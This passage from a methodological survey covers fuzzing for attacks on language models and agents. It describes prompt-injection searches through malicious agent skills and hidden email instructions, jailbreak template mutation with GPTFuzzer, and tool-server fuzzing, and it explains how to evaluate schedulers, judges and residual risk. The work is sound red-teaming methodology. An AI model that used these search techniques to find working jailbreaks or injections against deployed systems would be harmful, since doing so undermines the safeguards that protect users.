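*σ* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the task suits the part of the agent under test. *d* is the smallest number of function calls between any point the run reached and the target operation.

Suppose seed A has a rating of 6 and stopped four calls short, and neither it nor its path has had a turn. It scores 6 + 2 = 8. Seed B has a rating of 7 and stopped one call short, but it has had two turns and its path has had three. It scores 7 + 5 − 5 = 7, so A goes next even though B came closer. The penalty for earlier turns makes it harder for one promising seed to use up the budget.

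TrustProbe also uses the trace to choose what to mutate. It changes the task if the task suits the target poorly, the skill's description or instructions if the run stalled there, and the marked field if the run reached the operation without the marker. A judge given only the final response could not tell these cases apart. TrustProbe uses distance to select from the pool, but it returns every mutant to the pool without a coverage test.

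Initial seeds exposed 75 of the 104 vulnerabilities that TrustProbe found, and mutation exposed the other 29. Mutation found only about 9 (31% as many) with random scheduling, and about 11 (38%) without the language model's rating. These counts are small and come from agent sessions that vary between runs, but a large effect is plausible. TrustProbe groups its paths by target function, with nearly eight paths per group on average. It allows at most eight rounds of mutation per group, so one bad choice uses up a good part of them.

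Reaching a sensitive operation was much easier than controlling it. TrustProbe reached 1,150 of the 1,566 paths (73%) but confirmed an attack on only 104 (6.6%). A tester who reported 73% as coverage would give a very poor idea of how many attacks work.

### Edge coverage in tool servers

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) takes the model out of the fuzzing loop. The fuzzer sends inputs directly to the tools that agents call, on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Before the session, a language model reads each tool's description, selects suitable security checks and writes about 11 initial inputs. An ordinary fuzzer then mutates the inputs and keeps those that reach new edges, as AFL does.

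ToFu uses coverage-guided admission in its original form. Its speed is also closer to that of software fuzzing, at about 45 runs a second, or 2,700 in the minute it spends on each tool. It needs a different judge from software fuzzing, because a faulty tool often returns normally. For example, a tool that promises to open files only in one folder might open a file elsewhere without any error. ToFu therefore records, where it can, which files, network addresses and commands a tool uses, and compares them with what the tool's description allows.

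Ananto and colleagues tested 273 servers with ToFu and confirmed 253 bugs by hand. Coverage levelled off quickly. In much longer sessions on 34 of the servers, 73% of the tools reached at least 90% of their final coverage within the first minute, and 56% reached all of it. One minute per tool was also enough to find 231 of the 253 bugs. The other 22 appeared between 111 seconds and 70 minutes into a tool's session. It was therefore reasonable to move on to another tool when coverage levelled off early, though the first tool could still have undiscovered bugs.

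Coverage can also saturate because the inputs never reach a server's main code. Of the servers that other analysis tools flagged but ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran. Many server tools are also thin wrappers around larger programs, such as a web browser, whose code ToFu's coverage does not include.

Ananto and colleagues removed several parts of ToFu one at a time, but never the coverage feedback, so how much the feedback contributes is unknown. Starting without any initial inputs reduced the number of candidate bugs by 43%, more than any other change. Three runs of the full system found 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. Testers who fuzz tools this way should isolate them from the rest of the machine, because during the experiments one server deleted files outside its workspace and another started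 processes without limit.

### Two kinds of mutation for an agent's memory

Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve a few of them for each new request. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents U-Fuzz, a fuzzer that searches for cases where the stored facts are right but the agent uses them wrongly. U-Fuzz does not target violations of a safety policy, but it is the clearest exception to the practice of adding an input to the seed pool only when it succeeds.

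U-Fuzz changes the request or the agent's memory, one at a time. Suppose the memory contains a record that a user's sister lives in Leeds, and the request is for her city. U-Fuzz can reword the request, ask about another relative in the memory, or ask about someone who isn't in it. It can also leave the request alone and change the sister's city to York, delete the record, or edit an unrelated one. If the agent still retrieves Leeds ahead of York after the change to York, U-Fuzz records a failure.

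Before making extra variants, U-Fuzz tries every applicable type of mutation on every available target of every seed. It then keeps a mutant for the next round if the agent retrieved a record that no earlier test had reached, or a new combination of records. It gives a mutant higher priority if a mere rewording changed the ranking a lot. These decisions don't depend on whether the mutant caused a failure.

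Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with other searches on four memory systems, with 8,000 runs each and three repetitions. These are the averages over the four systems on one of their two benchmarks:

| Search | Different failures found | Share of memory records reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 17 | 31% |
| Language model predicts which mutants will fail | 27 | 40% |
| Coverage of memory records only | 30 | 56% |
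| U-Fuzz, memory changes only | 38 | 49% |
| U-Fuzz, request changes only | 43 | 52% |
| U-Fuzz, both | 59 | 58% |

The search guided by coverage alone reached almost as many records as U-Fuzz but found only half as many failures. Reaching a record once shows that the agent can retrieve it, but not that it will do so when the request is worded differently or after an update. U-Fuzz's extra signals distinguish different behaviours involving the same record, much as AFL distinguishes different routes through the same blocks of code. Some of U-Fuzz's advantage may instead come from trying every type of mutation systematically.

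Mutating the request produced failures sooner than mutating the memory, because U-Fuzz could reuse the same memory, but this search levelled off earlier. Mutating the memory later exposed failures that had not been found by mutating the request.

### The model's own decisions

These traces cover an agent's code, its tool calls and the records it retrieves, but not how the model decides what to do with them. ToFu tests the tools without a model, so it can show that a tool accepts a dangerous argument, but not whether a model would ever send one. U-Fuzz can show whether the agent retrieved the right record. If it did and the answer is still wrong, the failure happened after retrieval, and U-Fuzz does not locate it more precisely.

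TrustProbe runs the whole agent, and its results show that the way text reaches the model matters. When Yan Wang and colleagues sent the instructions from the 104 successful skills as ordinary user messages, only 33 attacks worked again. The agent called different functions or passed different arguments depending on the delivery, and the failures rarely involved an explicit refusal. The traces don't show why the model behaved differently.

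The lack of an internal signal matters most before the agent takes its first unsafe step. Suppose an agent reads two emails with hidden instructions, ignores both sets and summarises each email. The tool calls are identical, even if one email came much closer to changing the model's behaviour. A search guided by tool calls would treat the two emails alike, just as a yes-or-no judge scores two refusals the same. T-MAP's graph of tool calls has the same limit. An internal signal such as NeuronFuzz's might separate the two emails, but none of these three agent fuzzers uses one.

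## How to tell whether a schedule or a coverage signal helps

To find out whether a schedule or a coverage signal helps, a tester has to change only that part of the search. Many of the comparisons so far changed several parts at once. TemplateFuzz's random baseline, for example, chose both the seed and the mutation at random.

### Changing one part at a time

A comparison of attack searches should use the same initial seeds, mutating model and temperature, target model version, harmful requests, judge and budget. The obvious baseline for a seed selection rule is random selection. For a coverage signal, the baseline is a search that adds the same number of mutants to its pool but chooses them at random, because pool size alone can affect the result.

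Software researchers often leave this baseline out. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and tried to reproduce eight, including DARWIN, an award-winning fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide which kinds of mutation to apply. They replaced the algorithm with randomly changing weights and left the rest of the fuzzer alone. The two versions did not differ significantly in coverage. DARWIN ranked above AFL, but the experiment gives no reason to credit the evolutionary algorithm.

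A fuzzer can also win a comparison because it started with better seeds. For one target, the published files of the fuzzer PolyFuzz included 58 seeds for PolyFuzz and 39 for a competitor. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 edges and the competitor's covered 218. PolyFuzz's developers replied that all fuzzers had received the same seeds in the original experiment, but the developers had not kept those seeds. Of the papers in the review, 5% used different seeds for different fuzzers, and another 30% did not make clear whether they had.

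Even when two schedulers start from the same seeds, the choice of seeds can change the result. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared AFL and AFLFast on the program nm. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashes and AFL found 448. Starting from a small valid program, they found 24 and 23. In an attack search, a scheduler may likewise help a great deal when the initial templates are weak and hardly at all when they are strong, so a tester should try both kinds. The tester should also try more than one target, because AFLFast had no significant advantage on the two image and video programs in the same study.

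### Enough runs to rule out luck

Klees and colleagues found problems in all 32 fuzzing evaluations they examined. Seventeen did not report how many times each fuzzer was run, which probably means it was run once. A single run can be badly misleading. In one pair of runs on nm, AFL found about 1,200 crashes and AFLFast about 800, but over 30 runs the median was about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

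Practice had improved only partly by the time of the later review by Schloegel and colleagues. Of the papers they reviewed, 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment, 63% used no statistical test, and 73% gave no measure of how much the results varied.

The usual test is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the runs of both fuzzers together and calculates how often chance alone would separate the two fuzzers at least as clearly. Three runs per fuzzer are too few to reach the customary 5% level. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those every result in one group beats every result in the other, so even a perfect separation has a 10% probability under chance. With four runs each, that probability is 2 in 70, or 2.9%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per fuzzer.

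Comparing scheduling rules in GPTFuzzer takes many queries. In the 2024 comparison, its tree search beat the plain bandit by 4 percentage points, and the tree search's results had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. If the bandit's results varied as much, a tester would need about ten runs of each rule for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points. At 50,000 queries per run, that is a million queries. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 36 runs of each rule. Small improvements in scheduling are therefore hard to confirm, and a tester with only one model to check may do better to use those queries to test it.

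The length of the runs can also change which scheduler comes out ahead. With another set of seeds on nm, AFLFast led AFL by a median of 4 crashes to 0 after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24. Both differences were statistically significant. A tester limited to 500 queries needs to know which scheduler is ahead at 500, so published comparisons should plot results over the whole budget.

### Queries, tokens and running time

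Two searches with equal budgets in one unit can have very different budgets in another. Suppose a tester compares random selection with a scheduler that tends to pick long templates and with a coverage signal that is slow to compute. The numbers are invented:

| | Random selection | Scheduler | Coverage signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 queries | 10 | **14** | 13 |
| Tokens per query | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
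| Seconds per query | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Failures per million tokens | 20 | 14 | **26** |
| Failures per hour | **36** | 34 | 23 |

Each method ranks first under one unit of cost. The ranking of EcoFuzz, the bandit-based fuzzer, reversed in a similar way. Its developers reported that it found more paths than its competitors in the same number of runs. When Schloegel and colleagues measured branch coverage over time on three of the same programs, EcoFuzz did worse than AFL and AFLFast in every comparison but one, which was about even. They changed the measure of success as well as the unit of cost, so the switch from runs to time may explain only part of the reversal.

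Judging responses can take up much of a search's time. Yu and colleagues had several judges label the same 1,540 responses. Their own small classifier took 37 seconds, and GPT-4 took an hour and 27 minutes. At those speeds, judging a search of 50,000 queries would take the classifier 20 minutes and GPT-4 47 hours.

A query budget also leaves out calls to the mutating model. GPTFuzzer makes about 500 such calls both in a 50,000-query search that tries each template on 100 questions and in a 500-query search on a single question. The budget leaves out preparation as well. Four papers in the 2024 review gave the new fuzzer extra time to analyse the program or its seeds before timing began. In an attack search, preparation can include collecting calibration prompts and training a sparse autoencoder. Ren and colleagues' comparison of neuron criteria, for instance, gave every method the same number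 of mutants but not the same amount of time.

A tester who pays for each call cares most about queries and tokens, while one who runs an open model on rented hardware cares most about time. Publishing all three measures lets each reader use the relevant ones.

### When the judge is wrong

GPTFuzzer's classifier is a fairly accurate judge. On the 1,540 hand-labelled responses, it caught 94.12% of the violations and wrongly flagged 2.71% of the other responses. The published accuracy figures imply that about 35% of these responses were violations, and in such a mixture about 95% of the recorded successes are real. When violations are rarer, the same error rates have a much larger effect. For every 10,000 responses, the judge would record:

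| True success rate | Real successes recorded | False successes recorded | Share of recorded successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3,294 | 176 | 95% |
| 10% | 941 | 244 | 79% |
| 1% | 94 | 268 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 271 | 3% |

At a true success rate of 1%, the recorded rate is 3.6%, and only about a quarter of the recorded successes are real. GPT-4 would be a worse judge here because it wrongly flagged 8.24% of the harmless responses, so only about a tenth of its recorded successes would be real.

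A scheduler makes the problem worse because a judge's mistakes are not spread evenly over the seeds. Yu and colleagues sort responses into full refusal, partial refusal (the model plays the assigned role but withholds the harmful content), partial compliance (it gives the content with warnings) and full compliance (it gives the content without warnings). They count only the last two as violations. The classifier usually erred on responses that people also found hard to classify, so a template that produces many borderline refusals will probably collect more false successes than one that produces full refusals.

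Suppose seed A's mutants truly succeed 3% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals as successes. Seed B's mutants never succeed, but they produce borderline refusals, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of them. The recorded success rates are about 4% for A and 10% for B. A bandit will learn to prefer B, and B's descendants are likely to produce the same kind of refusal. Random selection would still give A half of the turns. Yet the bandit would appear to do better than random selection, because the judge would record more successes for it.

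The final count therefore needs a judge that did not guide the search. Otherwise the result can be inflated, as it was for FishFuzz, another of the eight fuzzers in the review. Schloegel and colleagues measured coverage on one program using FishFuzz's own version of it, which included extra code that only FishFuzz had tried to cover. FishFuzz covered 8.44% more edges than AFL++ on that version, but only 1.69% more on a standard version.

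False successes also get into the seed pool, because GPTFuzzer admits a template after one recorded success. If it tries a worthless template on 100 questions, and each refusal has an independent 2.71% chance of being misclassified as a success, the template has a 94% chance of being admitted.

Results on Llama 2 suggest that the problem was smaller there. At that error rate, only about five of GPTFuzzer's 77 initial templates would have had no recorded success on any of the 100 questions, even if none of them worked. In fact, 47 had none. If the same classifier judged these responses, it must have made far fewer mistakes on Llama 2's refusals than on those in the validation set, which came from ChatGPT. A tester therefore has to measure a judge's error rate on refusals from the model under test.

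Measuring how often the judge mistakes refusals for successes takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. If a person checks 300 refusals and finds that the judge flagged none, the error rate is probably below 1%, but showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Checking only the recorded successes takes less work. In the 1% example, a second check by GPT-4 would leave 87 real successes and 22 false ones if the two judges' mistakes were independent. More false ones would probably remain, because a borderline response is likely to mislead both judges, so a person should read at least the successes that decide the comparison.

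### Counting distinct failures

Real successes can still have the same cause. Klees and colleagues measured this on cxxfilt, a small tool that decodes names in compiled C++ programs. They took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had counted as unique and ran each on 812 later versions of the program. If an input stopped causing a crash after a fix, they assigned it to the bug that the fix had removed. All but about a hundred of the inputs came from nine bugs, and the rest still crashed the newest version or had no clear explanation.

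AFLFast's lead over AFL in unique crashes was highly statistically significant (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰), but after this sorting, its lead in bugs was not (*p* = 0.066). Counting bugs instead of crashes can even reverse the ranking of two fuzzers. MemLock, which looks for inputs that use too much memory, found significantly more unique crashes than AFL on three programs, but Schloegel and colleagues traced MemLock's crashes to three bugs and AFL's to four.

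Automatic grouping can split one bug across several groups or put different bugs in the same group. A common method groups crashes by the last few functions the program called. On cxxfilt, it produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, yet about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had no group of its own, so a tester who kept one crash per group could have missed it. Clustering jailbreaks by their embeddings could similarly split one technique because its prompts are worded differently, or merge two techniques that use similar words.

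Defining a failure by its fix is harder for a language model than for software. A good patch removes one bug without changing the rest of the program, but retraining a model on one attack may also stop unrelated attacks or make the model refuse more requests in general. Two attacks that stop working after the same retraining therefore need not have the same cause.

A more practical method is to resend each successful prompt a few times and label those that work again with the rule the response breaks and the technique the prompt uses. The labelers shouldn't know which search produced which prompt. A template that works on 80 requests then counts as one technique, and so do 80 rewordings of it. The tester can report separate counts of techniques, broken rules and combinations of the two, since the best search by one count may not be the best by another.

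Two searches that find the same number of distinct failures per run may find different totals over ten runs, because a rare failure may appear in only some of the runs. On cxxfilt, more than 31,000 inputs triggered one of the nine bugs, and only two inputs triggered another. Every run found the same three common bugs, but none found all nine.

### Testing as species discovery

When a search stops, the tester needs to know how likely the next test was to find something new. Böhme (2018) borrows a method from ecology in *STADS*. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest will never catch every species, but can use the rare species in the sample to estimate how many are missing. In fuzzing, each test is like a captured insect, and each kind of behaviour is like a species. Entropic treats fuzzing in the same way.

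A species that has appeared exactly once is a singleton. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next test shows a new species ≈ singletons / tests

Suppose a classifier has sorted 1,000 responses into categories, and 12 of the categories contain a single response. The estimated chance that the next test shows a new category is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the tester can expect one about every 83 tests. This works because exactly 12 of the 1,000 tests would each have shown a new category if run last, since no other test showed the same category.

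Böhme applied the method to AFL on an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million runs, 447 of the paths found were singletons, which gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next run would find a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million runs, there were 95 singletons, and the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. AFL's own display was less helpful, because the time it showed since the last new path had dropped from 18 minutes to 31 seconds even though discoveries had become much rarer.

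A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of species, including those not yet seen. For a large number of tests it is approximately

total species ≈ species seen + singletons² / (2 × doubletons)

where doubletons are species that have appeared exactly twice. If the 1,000 responses fall into 30 categories, with 12 singletons and 8 doubletons, the estimated total is 30 + 144/16 = 39, and the search has found about 77% of them. Such percentages are rough. AFL's estimated share of paths found was 77.6% after 12 hours and 97.9% after 24. The estimated total after a full week was 5,408 paths, and by that figure the shares had really been about 91% and 94%.

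The estimate also applies to a search that has found no violation. A first violation would be a new category, so the chance that the next test finds one is at most the chance that it finds any new category. Böhme uses the term "residual risk" for the chance that a flaw remains to be found. Independent tests allow a tighter limit. If 1,000 of them produce no violation, the violation rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever the number of singletons.

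### When the search learns from its results

Both limits assume that every test is a random draw from the same distribution, but a fuzzer that adds seeds to its pool changes the distribution as it runs. In the toy program that crashes on "ba", a fuzzer that changes one character at a time cannot turn "go" into "ba" in one step, so the risk on the next run is zero. Once it keeps "bo", each mutant of "bo" has a 1 in 512 chance of causing the crash. Nobody could have predicted this increase from a million earlier crash-free runs.

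Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) argue in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a tester cannot directly estimate the residual risk of a greybox fuzzer. The chance of finding new coverage is still an upper limit on that risk, but estimators designed for black-box fuzzing greatly underestimate this chance. A tester who relied on them might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk. This also casts doubt on Böhme's earlier figures for AFL, which came from the uncorrected formula.

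The researchers proposed two kinds of correction. The "reset" estimator counts only the singletons that have appeared since a recent seed joined the pool. The "mean local" estimator keeps a separate record for each seed and weights it by the seed's chance of selection. Suppose seed A has produced 900 of the 1,000 mutants, with 3 singletons among them, and seed B has produced the other 100, with 9 singletons. If the search now picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, the estimate is

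0.6 × 3/900 + 0.4 × 9/100 = 3.8%

This is three times the uncorrected 1.2%, because the search now uses the more productive seed B far more often than it did before.

Neither correction is accurate yet. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested both on eight programs. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and the mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70. The mean local estimator was too high partly because it assigns a high probability of finding something new to seeds the fuzzer has not yet mutated. That would be a serious problem in a short attack search, where much of the pool may still be untried.

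The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high because one test can produce several singletons. One run that reaches 23 new blocks of code gives an estimate of 23/1, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme therefore count the tests that contain at least one singleton. If a classifier checks each response for several features and the 12 singletons occur in only 5 responses, the estimate falls from 1.2% to 0.5%. In black-box fuzzing, this change reduced the typical error to about a fifth. In the mean local estimator, it reduced the average overestimate from a factor of 70 to about 33.

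A tester can avoid the problem by reserving part of the attack search's budget. At the end of the session, the tester freezes the pool and the selection probabilities, sends a few hundred more mutants, and counts how many show a category not seen earlier in the session. These tests are independent draws, so the count gives a direct estimate of how often the frozen search finds new categories. The estimate does not apply to a search that keeps updating its pool and probabilities.

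### Which attackers and categories the estimate covers

Böhme notes that the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer could generate from its seeds with its own mutations. GPTFuzzer, for instance, sends a single message and leaves the harmful question unchanged, so an estimate based on its results would not cover attacks that use several messages or reword the question. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore applies its estimate of residual risk only to attackers who have no more resources than the tester and no better fuzzer.

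The estimate also depends on how finely the classifier sorts responses. After 1,000 refusals, the estimate is zero if the only categories are "refusal" and "violation", and close to 100% if each different wording counts as its own category.

Classifier errors can also distort it. If the classifier misclassifies 1% of 1,000 responses, and the mistakes fall in different rare categories, they could account for 10 of the 12 singletons. The tester can check by reading those 12 responses.
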